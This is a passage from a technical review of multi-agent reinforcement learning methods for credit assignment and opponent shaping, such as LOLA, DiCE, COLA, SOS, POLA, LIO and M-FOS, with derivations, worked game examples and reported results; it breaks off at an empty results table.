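Malenfant and Richards built a task with this kind of dependence and tried the standard methods on it. Two agents move around a four-by-four grid with one key and two locked doors, one for each agent. An agent that opens its own door earns 0.5. When both doors are open, each agent earns a further 1 and the episode ends, so the first agent to use the key must drop it for the other to pick up. Each agent sees only the nine squares around it, and when it finds the key, nothing indicates whether the other agent has already used it and left it there. Malenfant and Richards call leaving the key for the other agent a hidden gift. They named the task Manitokan after a practice among Indigenous peoples of the North American plains, who left goods at effigies for others to take.

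The game is fully cooperative. An agent that has opened its door no longer needs the key, so it loses nothing by dropping it. The task therefore tests credit assignment without the conflict of interest in the prisoner's dilemma, and a failure here can't be the result of agents learning that selfishness earns more reward. For the same reason, agents trained with a method that succeeds here may still defect in a social dilemma.

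The algorithms were COMA, MAPPO, IPPO, VDN, QMIX, the related value-decomposition method QTRAN, MAVEN (designed for better exploration), SAF (which lets agents communicate during learning) and a plain actor-critic policy gradient. All had recurrent networks, which carry memory from step to step. Each algorithm trained with 10 random seeds, for 10,000 episodes in each of 32 parallel environments. Episodes lasted at most 150 steps.

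| What agents observed | Algorithms tested | Success at opening both doors |
|---|---|---|
| Nearby squares | All nine | All below a random policy |
| Nearby squares, own door open or not, holding key or not | COMA, MAPPO, QMIX, plain policy gradient | All below a random policy |
| Nearby squares, own last action | COMA, MAPPO, QMIX, plain policy gradient | Plain policy gradient far above random, the others near zero |

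A random policy opened both doors in only a few per cent of episodes, so a lower rate means that training had almost eliminated the behaviour. The algorithms failed in different ways. MAPPO and SAF agents learned to open their own doors and then kept the key. VDN, QMIX and QTRAN agents either kept the key or avoided it, and also lost most of their individual rewards. COMA agents occasionally dropped the key, but their training became unstable.

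Malenfant and Richards suspect that shared value updates mixed up the signals of rewarded and unrewarded agents. A simpler explanation for the value-decomposition methods' poor results may be that they are forms of Q-learning, which can struggle with this kind of task even without other agents. When one agent had to fetch a key and open one door alone, policy-gradient agents learned the task, but a deep Q-learning agent never got above 50% success even after extensive tuning.

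The plain policy gradient improved when each agent received its last action as an input. The agent can then remember that it dropped the key and connect this with the joint reward later in the same episode. One past action was enough, and eight worked about as well, but when Malenfant and Richards shuffled the order of the eight, success fell almost to zero. So at least part of the original failure came from ordinary partial observability, because agents lacked information about their own behaviour.

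A bonus for dropping the key after opening the door did not solve the task either. Success rose faster, but the agents still struggled, which suggests that missing credit for the drop was not the only obstacle. Choosing at random which agent moved first in each episode almost eliminated success, so the successful agents may have learned fixed roles rather than a general habit of passing on the key.

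The co-player's learning plausibly still affects the value of dropping the key in this task. Dropping the key earns the joint reward only if the co-player has learned to use it, and the co-player can learn this only if it sometimes finds the key. An early drop therefore gives the co-player practice that makes later drops more valuable. The experiment does not measure this effect separately. One way to isolate it would be to replace the co-player with a fixed program that always uses the key when it finds it. If the learner still kept the key, the cause would be something other than the co-player's learning.

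### The correction term and its derivation

Malenfant and Richards attribute the remaining instability of the policy-gradient agents to the co-player's changing policy, and derive a correction for it. They split an agent's objective into an individual part and a joint part, $J=J_d+J_c$, where $J_c$ is the expected discounted joint reward. The corrected gradient for agent j, with co-player i, is

$$\mathbb E\Big[\nabla_{\theta^j}\log\pi^j(a^j\mid o^j)\,Q(o^j,a^j)+\Psi\,\nabla_{\theta^j}\nabla_{\theta^i}J_c(\theta^i)\Big],\qquad \Psi=\frac{1}{\mathbb E\big[\log\pi^j_c(a^j\mid o^j)\big]}$$

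The first term is the ordinary policy gradient. In the second, $\pi^j_c$ is agent j's policy at the step where the joint reward arrives. The self-correction variant replaces the co-player's parameters and policy with the agent's own, so an agent can calculate it without access to the co-player.

The derivation assumes that the reward splits into individual and joint parts and that the episode was successful. It starts from the usual proof of the policy gradient, where the reward's gradient is normally zero. Malenfant and Richards argue that the joint reward's gradient is not zero, because the reward depends on a co-player whose policy changes. To estimate this gradient, they weight the joint reward by the logarithm of the co-player's action probability, treat the two factors as statistically independent, and divide by the expected logarithm. They then substitute the result for the reward's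 gradient in the proof.

Several of these steps do not hold. The joint reward is a fixed number that the environment gives when both doors are open. Policies affect how likely the agents are to receive it, and the ordinary policy gradient already accounts for that. The co-player's future policy could add to that gradient only if the derivation included an update of the co-player and a later episode, but it includes neither. The independence step also fails, because both agents must act correctly to receive the joint reward. Considering only successful episodes makes the dependence stronger.

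The correction also has the wrong shape, because $\nabla_{\theta^j}\nabla_{\theta^i}J_c$ is a matrix and can't be added to a gradient, which is a vector. The learning-mediated part of the gradient in the previous section contains a similar matrix, but multiplies it by a vector that measures how much the agent gains from each change in the co-player. The correction multiplies its matrix only by the number Ψ, which leaves it a matrix. Ψ also has the wrong sign. It is the expected logarithm of a probability, which is minus the entropy (a measure of how random the policy is), but Malenfant and Richards equate it with the entropy itself. Ψ is therefore negative, and the correction, taken literally, reverses the sign of the quantity it rescales.

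The derivation therefore does not support the claim that the term accounts for a co-player's learning. This is clearest for self-correction, which does not include the co-player's parameters or updates. Judging from the published algorithm, self-correction is closer to an extra weight on the joint reward that grows as the agent becomes more certain of its final action.

The self-correction term may still be useful. In runs of up to 26,000 episodes, with the last action as an input, all the policy-gradient agents reached fairly high joint success. Success varied most without correction, somewhat less with the full correction, and least with self-correction. Adding a bonus for random behaviour, another common way to stabilise learning, made little difference after the early episodes. Reversing the sign of the self-correction term made agents compete for the key and stop dropping it, so the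 term affects cooperation.

Malenfant and Richards also compared self-correction with two versions of LOLA, which does differentiate through a co-player's update. Both versions reached a median success similar to self-correction's, but with more variance, and their median over the whole of training was below the plain policy gradient's. This suggests that self-correction is more stable in this task, where the designer can separate the joint reward from the individual ones, but it does not show that the agents benefit from modelling learning. Malenfant and Richards report a correlation of 0.996 between the size of the self-correction term and the success rate, but a term calculated from the joint reward should correlate with success anyway. A better test would compare self-correction with a policy gradient that gives the joint reward more weight, which they did not try.

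### Telling the causes apart

It makes sense to check for partial observability and poor exploration first, because they are easier to fix and much more common than rewards that depend on other agents' learning.

| Sign | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| A recurrent network or an extra input, such as the last action, fixes the failure | Partial observability |
| The joint reward almost never appears in the training data, and a temporary bonus or a few demonstrations fix the failure | Poor exploration |
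| The agent fails even with a fixed, competent co-player | Partial observability, poor exploration or a weak algorithm |
| The agent's behaviour in one episode changes what the co-player does after its next update, and this changes the agent's later rewards | Learning-mediated effect |
| Better critics, more memory and larger batches leave the result unchanged, but the agent does well if its objective includes later episodes | Learning-mediated effect |

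*Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey et al., 2026) provides more precise tests for partial observability. One test compares the returns of agents trained with and without memory under matched conditions. Another measures how much an agent's history helps to predict its action once its current observation is known, and compares the result with shuffled data to rule out chance. Agents used their history in all 37 common test scenarios, but memory improved returns in only 16, so an agent that uses its memory does not necessarily need it.

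Another measure checks whether one agent's private information helps predict another's action. It detected such a link in one of five layouts of the cooking game Overcooked, and in nine of eleven layouts of a newer version that deliberately hides information from teammates. All these measures describe policies after training, so they can reveal how agents influence each other within an episode but not how they influence each other's learning.

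A negative result needs careful interpretation. Memory gave no significant advantage in Hanabi, a card game in which players cannot see their own cards, but Tessera and colleagues attribute this to the algorithms' failure to use memory well. Poor exploration can be just as hard to rule out as a cause. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues found that exploration limited COMA's use with larger teams more than the centralised critic did. Han, Dastani and Wang (2026), in *Credit Assignment and Focused Exploration for Sparse-reward Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, attribute teams' failures when rewards are rare to both unfocused exploration and ambiguous credit.

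Falling returns are weak evidence of a learning-mediated effect, even if every update improves an agent's return against its current co-player. Returns can fall in the same way in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where, with the payoffs used here, neither agent can influence the direction of the other's update. If the co-players' policies stay fixed during training and after deployment, there is no learning-mediated effect for standard methods to miss.

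## Differentiating through the other agent's next update

If co-players keep learning, an agent can predict their next update and differentiate its own return through that prediction. LOLA (Foerster et al.) does this by simulating a future update of the co-player, called a look-ahead. The agent's gradient then includes how its policy affects its return by changing what the co-player learns. To simulate the update, the agent has to know or estimate the co-player's policy, rewards and learning rule.

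### Deriving the LOLA update

Suppose agent A expects agent B to take one naive gradient step of size η:

$$\Delta\theta^B=\eta\,\nabla_{\theta^B}V^B(\theta^A,\theta^B)$$

A LOLA agent maximises $V^A(\theta^A,\theta^B+\Delta\theta^B)$, its return after B's step, instead of its return against B's current policy. If the step is small, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

$$V^A(\theta^A,\theta^B+\Delta\theta^B)\approx V^A(\theta^A,\theta^B)+(\Delta\theta^B)^{\top}\,\nabla_{\theta^B}V^A(\theta^A,\theta^B)$$

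B's step depends on A's policy, because B's return does. Differentiating with respect to $\theta^A$ therefore gives three terms:

$$\underbrace{\nabla_{\theta^A}V^A}_{\text{direct}}+\underbrace{\big[\nabla_{\theta^A}\nabla_{\theta^B}V^A\big]\Delta\theta^B}_{\text{anticipation}}+\underbrace{\eta\,\big[\nabla_{\theta^A}\nabla_{\theta^B}V^B\big]\nabla_{\theta^B}V^A}_{\text{shaping}}$$

The direct term is the naive gradient. The anticipation term corrects it for B's upcoming update but treats that update as fixed. The shaping term accounts for A's influence on B's update.

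Foerster and colleagues drop the anticipation term. When they differentiate the Taylor expansion, they ignore the fact that $\nabla_{\theta^B}V^A$ also depends on $\theta^A$, because their interest is in shaping. With a step size of δ for A, the LOLA update is then

$$\theta^A\leftarrow\theta^A+\delta\,\nabla_{\theta^A}V^A+\delta\eta\,\big[\nabla_{\theta^A}\nabla_{\theta^B}V^B\big]\nabla_{\theta^B}V^A$$

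The shaping term has the same three factors as the learning-mediated part of the gradient derived earlier. The only difference is that LOLA calculates how much A gains from a change in B using A's current parameters rather than its parameters in the next episode.

In the two-round game, A's return is p(2 − k) and B's is p(2k − 1). The direct term is −p and the shaping term is η × 2 × (2 − k). With p = 0.5, k = 0 and η = 0.2, they add up to −0.5 + 0.8 = +0.3, the two-episode effect found earlier. A LOLA agent therefore starts to reciprocate where a naive learner would not. The anticipation term would add 0.2, because B's predicted p after the update is 0.3, so reciprocating would reduce A's return by 0.3 instead of 0.5.

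The assumed step size η strongly affects the outcome. In the table, the game starts at p = 0.5 and k = 0, both agents actually take steps of 0.2, and only the η in A's formula varies.

| Assumed η | Outcome | A's return | B's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Endless cycle, with p between about 0.2 and 1 | Varies | Varies |
| 0.4 | k = 0.75, p = 1 | 1.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 or more | k = 1, p = 1 | 1 | 1 |

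With η = 0.2, the shaping term is at most 0.8, so once B helps nearly every time, the direct term of −p outweighs it and A reciprocates less. A's formula looks ahead only one update, so it leaves out the benefit in later episodes. Adding the anticipation term turns the cycle into a slow spiral towards k = 0.5 and p = 0.6. With η at 0.5 or more, A reciprocates fully, but partly because the linear formula wrongly credits A for raising p when p is already at its maximum of 1.

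Results in the iterated prisoner's dilemma are similarly sensitive to η. *COLA* (Willi, Letcher and colleagues, 2022) compared several methods of this kind and found that all of them ended in mutual defection at a look-ahead rate (the paper's name for η) of 0.03. At a rate of 1, LOLA learned tit-for-tat.

### Estimating the shaping term from samples

Outside small matrix games, an agent has to estimate these derivatives from episodes it has played. Foerster and colleagues derive an estimator for the matrix in the shaping term:

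$$\nabla_{\theta^A}\nabla_{\theta^B}V^B=\mathbb E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t r^B_t\Big(\sum_{l=0}^{t}\nabla_{\theta^A}\log\pi^A(a^A_l\mid s_l)\Big)\Big(\sum_{l=0}^{t}\nabla_{\theta^B}\log\pi^B(a^B_l\mid s_l)\Big)^{\top}\right]$$

The estimator multiplies each of B's rewards by two sums, one over A's actions up to that point and one over B's. It is correct on average because the agents choose their actions independently in each state, but it is very noisy.

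The two-round game shows why. Suppose p and k are both 0.5. Only the outcome where B helps and A helps in return contributes to the estimate, and it has a probability of ¼. B's reward of 2 is multiplied by 1/p and 1/k, which gives 8. All other outcomes give 0. The average is 2, which is correct, but the standard deviation is about 3.5. If p and k are both 0.1, the estimate is 200 in one episode out of a hundred and 0 in the rest, with a standard deviation of about 20. Longer games add more noise because both sums then include many actions that did not affect the reward. This helps explain why Foerster and colleagues used batches of 4,000 episodes.

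Another problem is that automatic differentiation in deep learning libraries can drop the shaping term. The usual way to get a policy gradient from these libraries is to differentiate the log-probability of each action multiplied by the sampled return, which the library treats as a fixed number. B's simulated update then has no recorded dependence on A's parameters, so the shaping term is zero when A differentiates through it.

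Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2018), in *DiCE*, solve this with an operator they call MagicBox. If τ is the sum of the log-probabilities of a set of actions, the operator is

$$\square=\exp\big(\tau-\operatorname{stop}(\tau)\big)$$

where "stop" tells the library to treat its argument as a constant. The value of the expression is always exp(0) = 1, so multiplying a reward by it changes nothing. Its derivative, however, is the derivative of τ, and it can be differentiated again and again. DiCE multiplies each reward by the operator applied to all actions, by both agents, up to that step. Differentiating the result gives correct estimates of derivatives of any order. In a one-parameter example whose true second derivative is −4, the usual method applied twice gives −2.

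DiCE also works with a baseline. In *DiCE*, Foerster and colleagues tested the method on the iterated prisoner's dilemma with 100,000 samples. The estimated gradients had a correlation of 0.999 with the exact ones, and the estimated second derivatives had a correlation of 0.97.

The resulting algorithm, LOLA-DiCE, no longer needs the Taylor expansion. A copies B's parameters, then plays simulated episodes against the copy and lets it take a policy-gradient step, repeating the play and the update as many times as desired. A then plays another batch against the updated copy and differentiates its own return through the whole sequence. This keeps the anticipation term that the original LOLA drops. In a test with batches of 64 episodes, each 150 rounds long, LOLA-DiCE agents learned to cooperate, while the original LOLA did not learn stably. These batches were more than 60 times smaller than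 those originally used for LOLA, although every look-ahead step needs a new batch.

The original DiCE relies on sampled returns. *Loaded DiCE* (2019) modifies the objective to also use a critic's value estimates, which lets the user accept some bias in exchange for less noise in derivatives of any order.

### What LOLA agents learned

In the iterated prisoner's dilemma experiment, Foerster and colleagues also trained LOLA agents on sampled gradients and measured how often agents played tit-for-tat.

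| Learners | Gradients | Tit-for-tat | Average reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Exact | 20.8% | −1.98 |
| LOLA | Exact | 81.0% | −1.06 |
| Naive | Sampled | 20.0% | −1.98 |
| LOLA | Sampled | 66.4% | −1.17 |

Foerster and colleagues describe the percentages as the probability that agents play tit-for-tat. They cannot be the share of runs that ended in mutual tit-for-tat, because naive learners would then have averaged a reward of about −1.8. The rewards are easier to interpret. Mutual defection gives −2 and mutual cooperation gives −1. LOLA agents obtained most of the gains from cooperation, even with sampled gradients.

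LOLA also helped in iterated matching pennies. With exact gradients, LOLA agents played the equilibrium in 98.8% of cases, compared with 0% for naive learners. Foerster and colleagues suggest that a LOLA agent anticipates that by exploiting the co-player now, it would leave itself easier to exploit after the co-player's next update.

In the Coin Game, when LOLA agents could read each other's parameters, about 80% of the coins they picked up were of their own colour. When each agent instead had to estimate the other's policy from its observed actions, the share fell to about 60%. Agents that ignore colour score about 50%, so estimating the policy removed most of the benefit. Foerster and colleagues attribute this to redundancy in neural networks. Many different sets of weights produce the same behaviour, so an agent can't infer the other's weights from its behaviour, and errors in the estimated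 weights add noise and bias to the gradient.

### Is it worth reasoning one level further?

The LOLA formula treats the co-player as a naive learner. A second-order LOLA agent assumes that its co-player uses LOLA, so computing its update requires third derivatives. Foerster and colleagues used exact gradients to test whether this brings an advantage. The table shows average rewards per step, with the row player's first.

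| | Naive | LOLA | Second-order LOLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Naive** | −1.99, −1.99 | −1.54, −1.28 | −1.46, −1.46 |
| **LOLA** | −1.28, −1.54 | −1.04, −1.04 | −1.14, −1.17 |

A naive learner does better by switching to LOLA, whether its co-player is a naive learner or a LOLA agent. Against a LOLA agent, switching from LOLA to second-order LOLA lowers an agent's reward from −1.04 to −1.17. When both agents use LOLA, then, neither gains by switching to another rule in this small set. Foerster and colleagues note that an adversary using global search rather than gradients might still exploit LOLA.

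The table also shows that LOLA scores higher than a naive learner when the two play each other, −1.28 against −1.54. Lu and colleagues report nearly the same figures, −1.30 and −1.52. They found that M-FOS, which learns from whole sequences of co-player updates, gains a much larger advantage.

### Two LOLA agents are wrong about each other

In self-play, each LOLA agent predicts that its co-player will take a naive step, but the co-player takes a LOLA step. These wrong predictions lead to bad outcomes in some games, such as Chicken. Suppose A goes straight with probability a and B with probability b, with the payoffs that Lu and colleagues use, where each driver gets −100 for a crash. A's direct term is 1 − 100b, so A should swerve if B goes straight more than 1% of the time. But the shaping term, 100η(1 + 100a), always pushes A towards going straight, because this teaches a naive B to swerve.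 With a = b = 0.5 and η = 0.1, the direct term is −49 and the shaping term is +510. B's calculation is the same, so both agents learn to go straight.

With these payoffs and high look-ahead rates, Willi and colleagues found that agents using the Taylor version of LOLA crashed. Agents using an exact version, which differentiates the return after B's step without the Taylor expansion, swerved. Chicken was the only game in which they found that the two versions learned differently, so the approximation may have contributed to the crashes along with the wrong prediction.

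An obvious fix is to keep adding levels of reasoning until the predictions stop changing. If this process converges and some technical conditions hold, each agent predicts the other correctly. But it doesn't always converge, even in simple games. Willi and colleagues show that in one quadratic game with a look-ahead rate of 1, part of the update doubles with every level.

Their own method, Consistent LOLA (COLA), skips the intermediate levels. It trains two neural networks, $f^A$ and $f^B$, which take both agents' parameters as input and output each agent's update. The training objective is to satisfy two equations at once:

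$$f^A=\eta\,\nabla_{\theta^A}V^A(\theta^A,\theta^B+f^B),\qquad f^B=\eta\,\nabla_{\theta^B}V^B(\theta^A+f^A,\theta^B)$$

If both conditions hold, each agent responds to the step the other actually takes. COLA needs only second derivatives. On the iterated prisoner's dilemma with a look-ahead rate of 1, its remaining error was about 1, compared with 381 for fourth-order LOLA. COLA agents learned a noisy version of tit-for-tat in that game and earned close to the best possible total, while in Chicken they swerved.

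COLA also did well in a version of the ultimatum game, where one player offers to split $10 5–5 or 8–2, and the other can reject an unfair offer, leaving both with nothing. COLA was the only method tested that consistently reached the even split at a high look-ahead rate, though at low rates every method reached the 8–2 split.

All of these games have very few parameters, and COLA needs full access to both agents' returns and gradients. Willi and colleagues leave deep reinforcement learning and games with more than two players to future work.

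### LOLA can move agents away from an equilibrium

At an equilibrium where every agent's own gradient is zero, naive learners stop. LOLA agents may not, because the shaping term can still be nonzero. Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*, built a simple example around two people on a tandem bicycle who face in opposite directions. They push the pedals with forces x and y, where a negative number means pedalling backwards. Each wants to minimise a loss, the negative of a return:

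$$L^1=(x+y)^2-2x,\qquad L^2=(x+y)^2-2y$$

The shared squared term penalises them for working against each other, but each would also like to pedal forwards. Naive gradients are zero wherever x + y = 1, and the average loss there is 0. Two LOLA agents with a step size of α come to rest only where

$$x+y=\frac{1-2\alpha}{1-4\alpha}$$

With α = 0.1, this is 4/3 and the average loss is 4/9. Each agent pushes harder because it expects the other to give way, and both end up worse off. Letcher and colleagues call this behaviour "arrogant".

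Removing the shaping term solves the problem and leaves the direct and anticipation terms, a method called LookAhead that Zhang and Lesser published in 2010. Letcher and colleagues prove that LookAhead converges to a stable equilibrium if it starts close to one and takes small enough steps. But LookAhead agents mostly defect in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, so predicting the co-player's next update isn't enough for cooperation, and LOLA agents' cooperation must come from the shaping term.

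Stable Opponent Shaping (SOS) multiplies the shaping term by a number p between 0 and 1, which it recalculates at every update. Two rules determine p:

- The combined step must never point against the LookAhead step, so p is reduced whenever shaping would reverse it.
- Once the agents' naive gradients are small, p may be no larger than their squared length, so the shaping term fades out near an equilibrium.

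SOS has the same local convergence guarantee as LookAhead, and its updates can converge only to points where all naive gradients are zero. It reached an average loss of 0 in the tandem game and did as well as LOLA in the iterated prisoner's dilemma.

Agents can still converge to a poor outcome, because always defecting is also an equilibrium, and fading out the shaping term too early could leave them there. Letcher and colleagues chose a small threshold for the second rule to keep agents from settling at poor equilibria. The convergence guarantee also requires small steps. Willi and colleagues found that SOS agents crash in Chicken at high look-ahead rates, as LOLA agents do, and proved that SOS diverges in a simple zero-sum game when the rate is above 1.

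Letcher suggested that LOLA disturbs equilibria because it wrongly models the other agent as a naive learner. Willi and colleagues later disproved this with the tandem game, where even agents that predict each other correctly can move away from every equilibrium. COLA and SOS therefore each address only one of two separate faults.

### The same behaviour can lead to different updates

A gradient depends on how a policy is parameterized as well as on what the policy does. Two networks with different weights may behave identically now but differently after the same kind of update. In naive learning, this often affects only how fast agents learn. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Zhao, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) showed that in LOLA it can determine whether they learn to cooperate.

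In experiments on the iterated prisoner's dilemma, well-tuned LOLA agents always found tit-for-tat with the usual five-parameter policies. When the parameters were replaced with linear combinations of one another, LOLA never found tit-for-tat, even though the agents could still express all the same policies. With neural networks in place of the five parameters, LOLA failed when the gains from cooperation were small.

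Proximal LOLA (POLA) instead measures distance by behaviour. Agent A looks for the policy that earns the most after B's predicted response, minus a penalty for how much A's action probabilities change. It predicts B's response in the same way, with a penalty on changes in B's action probabilities. If each of these optimisation problems has a single solution, agents that behave identically before an update also behave identically after it. LOLA is the special case in which both problems use a linear approximation and the penalty applies to parameters instead of behaviour.

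Calculating the exact POLA update usually takes too much computation, so in practice the agent takes many small gradient steps on each problem. This makes the result only approximately independent of the parameters. Zhao and colleagues tested this version with recurrent networks that remember the whole game, on a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs almost exactly one third of the standard ones. POLA agents nearly always cooperated with each other and defected against a program that always defects, while LOLA agents often learned to defect unconditionally.

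In the Coin Game, POLA agents came close to the maximum cooperative score, while LOLA agents soon learned to defect. Zhao and colleagues caution against directly comparing this LOLA result with the apparently contradictory 80% that Foerster and colleagues reported. POLA performed almost as well when agents had to estimate each other's policies from observed actions. Independence from the parameters helps most in this setting, because an agent that cannot see its co-player's weights can choose any convenient model that reproduces the behaviour.

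POLA requires more computation because each update usually needs many simulated batches, and it has more settings to tune. The agents in the experiments also had a perfect simulator of the game.

### A longer look-ahead can turn cooperation into extortion

Simulating one co-player update misses most of the long-term benefit of reciprocity, and DiCE makes it possible to simulate many. Meulemans and colleagues varied the number of look-ahead steps in self-play, training pairs of LOLA-DiCE agents on the iterated prisoner's dilemma with exact gradients. The agents cooperated when they looked a few steps ahead but earned low rewards when they looked many steps ahead.

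The low rewards came from two agents trying to extort each other, not from agents that had learned to defect unconditionally. Meulemans and colleagues showed this by freezing a policy trained with 20 look-ahead steps and training a new naive learner against it. The naive learner ended up cooperating on unfair terms, so the frozen policy was an extortion policy.

This happens because the simulated co-player starts with the real co-player's current parameters and then learns naively. After a few steps it still behaves much like the real co-player, which resists extortion, but after 20 steps it has become a naive learner that has given in. Meulemans and colleagues restored much of the lost reward by adding a naive gradient to the update, which gives more weight to the co-player's current policy. When agents train together, meeting a co-player that resists extortion can also turn extortion into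 cooperation.

The two-round game has the same incentive. Suppose B's p starts at 0.5 and A simulates 20 of B's updates with a step size of 0.2. B's p reaches 1 if k is at least 0.5625, so reciprocating more than that only reduces A's reward. With k = 0.5625 and p = 1, A would earn about 1.44 per episode and B about 0.13.

One formula in this paper almost certainly contains a misprint that matters for implementing the update. As printed, the co-player follows the gradient of the *learning-aware agent's* return. But the text describes the co-player's steps as naive, which means that it follows its own return, and the corresponding equation in *DiCE* uses the co-player's return. The printed version also makes little sense, because a co-player that maximised the learning-aware agent's return would already be doing what that agent wants and would not need shaping.

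### Learning what to pay a co-player

An agent can also influence what others learn by rewarding them. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (2020) introduces an agent called LIO, which learns an incentive function as well as a policy. The function takes the agent's own observation and the other agents' actions, and returns a reward for each of the other agents but not for the agent itself.

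Training alternates between two updates. If ψ are the parameters of A's incentive function and $U^B$ is the total payment B can expect, B learns from its ordinary rewards and the payments together, with a learning rate of β:

$$\tilde\theta^B=\theta^B+\beta\,\nabla_{\theta^B}\big(V^B+U^B\big)$$

A then changes ψ to increase its own return from the environment after B's update. By the chain rule, the gradient is

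$$\beta\,\big[\nabla_{\psi}\nabla_{\theta^B}U^B\big]\,\nabla_{\tilde\theta^B}V^A$$

This is LOLA's shaping term with payments in place of A's behaviour. If LIO treated paying as another action for the policy to choose, trajectory-based credit would have the same problem with payments as it has with A's help in the two-round game.

In some games, an agent can shape another's learning with payments but not with its own behaviour. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where LOLA's shaping term is zero, A can pay B an amount w for cooperating. Cooperating then changes B's reward by w − 1 instead of −1, so B learns to cooperate if w is above 1. B's cooperation is worth 2 to A, so both agents benefit if w is between 1 and 2.

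The gradient above contains only the benefit of paying, so A's objective must include the cost separately. Otherwise, A would have no reason to stop raising its payments. The cost can also exceed the benefit. In the two-round game with p = 0.5, k = 0 and β = 0.2, paying 1 each time B helps costs A 0.5 in the first episode and earns it 0.4 in the second. A therefore loses 0.1 over two episodes and comes out ahead only after a third, which brings in another 0.4. Returning the favour was already worth +0.3 after two episodes, because A's help gives B twice what it costs A, while a payment gives B exactly what A pays.

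In its basic form, LIO needs a perfect model of the other agents' parameters and gradients, although it can estimate their policies instead. It also needs a way to give other agents incentives that their learning algorithms treat as reward. A designer can build this into a simulation or a market, but an agent that meets unfamiliar co-players usually cannot rely on it.

### When to use this approach

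Differentiating through an update makes most sense when the co-player's learning rule is known, for example because the same team trains both agents, or when a model can predict the co-player's updates well. LOLA needs the co-player's return function, its parameters and a reasonable guess at its step size. Later methods have not generally removed this requirement. *Preference-based opponent shaping in differentiable games* (2024), for example, still assumes access to the co-player's learning algorithm, rewards and gradients.

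Small policies are the safest choice because their gradients can often be computed exactly, which removes estimation noise. Larger policies are also possible. Meulemans and colleagues found that LOLA-DiCE behaved much the same with recurrent sequence models as with exact gradients, but the agents could still read their co-players' parameters. If agents have to estimate those parameters from behaviour, POLA is the better option, as long as a simulator is available and there is enough computing power for its many batches.

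The look-ahead should be short if the co-player may also be learning-aware, but η still needs tuning because too small a value leads back to defection. Games like Chicken, where a wrong prediction can be disastrous, warrant testing the agents against each other at several values of η before trusting the result. If the co-player's learning rule is unknown or its behaviour changes only over many updates, an agent can learn more from observing its actual updates than from simulating one.

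## Extending the trajectory across the other agent's updates

To learn from a co-player's actual updates, an agent has to keep collecting rewards while the co-player changes. It plays a series of episodes, called a meta-episode. The co-player updates its policy after each episode, while the agent updates only at the end of the series, using the rewards from all the episodes. The agent treats the meta-episode as one long trajectory, so an action in an early episode gets credit for rewards in later ones, including rewards that changed because the co-player learned from that action. The agent doesn't need to simulate the co-player's updates or differentiate its learning rule.

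### The meta-game

Lu and colleagues formalise this as a meta-game, in which each complete episode counts as one step. The state consists of all players' current parameters. The agent's move is to choose a policy for the next episode, and its reward is the return of that episode. The co-players' learning rules then determine the next state. For an agent A that faces one co-player B over M episodes, the objective is

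$$\max_{\mu}\;\mathbb E\left[\sum_{m=1}^{M}V^A(\theta^A_m,\theta^B_m)\right]$$

where μ is A's rule for choosing its parameters $\theta^A_m$ from what it has observed so far. The expectation covers B's starting parameters as well as the randomness of play, because each meta-episode begins with a new co-player.

B's parameters change during the meta-episode, but they follow a fixed rule, so the same state and move always lead to the same distribution of next states. Ordinary reinforcement learning requires only this of an environment, so A can use any single-agent algorithm. The argument fails if B's learning rule itself changes, for example because B is also learning-aware and adjusts how it shapes A between meta-episodes.

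The two-round game makes a very small meta-game, in which A chooses a new k (its probability of returning a favour) for every episode and B then updates p (its probability of helping) with a step size of 0.2, as before. One can find A's best plan by working backwards from the last episode. For a meta-episode of 20 episodes that starts at p = 0.5, the plan is:

| Episode | A's k | B's p | A's return | B's return |
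|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.9 | 1.125 | 0.45 |
| 4 to 18 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 each | 0 each |
| 19 | 0 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.6 | −0.8 |

A reciprocates fully until B helps every time, then returns just enough favours to keep B's gradient at zero, and stops reciprocating when too few episodes remain for B's reaction to matter. A's total is about 28.4, compared with 1.8 if it never reciprocates and 19.1 if it always does. B's total is −0.15, slightly worse than the 0 it would get by never helping. This plan requires A to change its policy during the meta-episode, so much of the work on meta-games concerns how an agent adapts within one.

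Some methods for the meta-game still use derivatives of learning updates. Meta-MAPG, which Dong-Ki Kim and colleagues published in 2021, learns only the parameters an agent starts from and assumes that all agents then learn naively. Its gradient has one term for the starting policy's direct effect, one for its effect on the agent's own later updates, and one for its effect on the co-players' later updates. The last term, called peer learning, serves the same purpose as LOLA's shaping term but covers a chain of updates. In practice, the chain cannot be long. Lu and colleagues note that Meta-MAPG handled only seven updates in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, so they built M-MAML, a variant with exact gradients, for comparisons over 100 updates.

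Meta-Value Learning (Cooijmans et al., 2023) trains a function that takes all agents' current parameters and estimates an agent's total return over future updates. The agent then follows the gradient of this estimate instead of the gradient of its current return. This avoids differentiating through a long chain of updates but still requires access to the co-players' parameters.

### M-FOS

Lu and colleagues' own method, Model-Free Opponent Shaping (M-FOS), trains the rule μ directly with general-purpose optimisers. In matrix games, μ is a small neural network that takes both players' memory-one policies as input and outputs M-FOS's next policy. M-FOS therefore needs access to the co-player's parameters in these games, but not to its learning rule or rewards. A meta-episode lasts 100 episodes, with returns calculated exactly.

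Against a naive learner in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, M-FOS averaged −0.51 per step and the naive learner −2.14. The naive learner would have done better by always defecting, which earns at least −2. An extortion policy that never changes cannot push a co-player's score that low. M-FOS first played tit-for-tat until the learner cooperated enough, then alternated between an extortion-like policy and a defecting one. The learner's gradient steps were too small for it to reach its best response before M-FOS changed policy again. Lu and colleagues also trained M-FOS against a co-player that sees the next policy in advance and plays nearly the best response to it. With no delay to exploit, M-FOS learned something close to a fixed extortion policy, which earned it −0.71.

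Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS both with PPO and with a genetic algorithm, which keeps the best of many randomly altered networks. Their published headline scores need careful reading because they give the better of the two results for each co-player. The table shows both results, with M-FOS's score first.

| Co-player | M-FOS with PPO | M-FOS with genetic algorithm |
|---|---|---|
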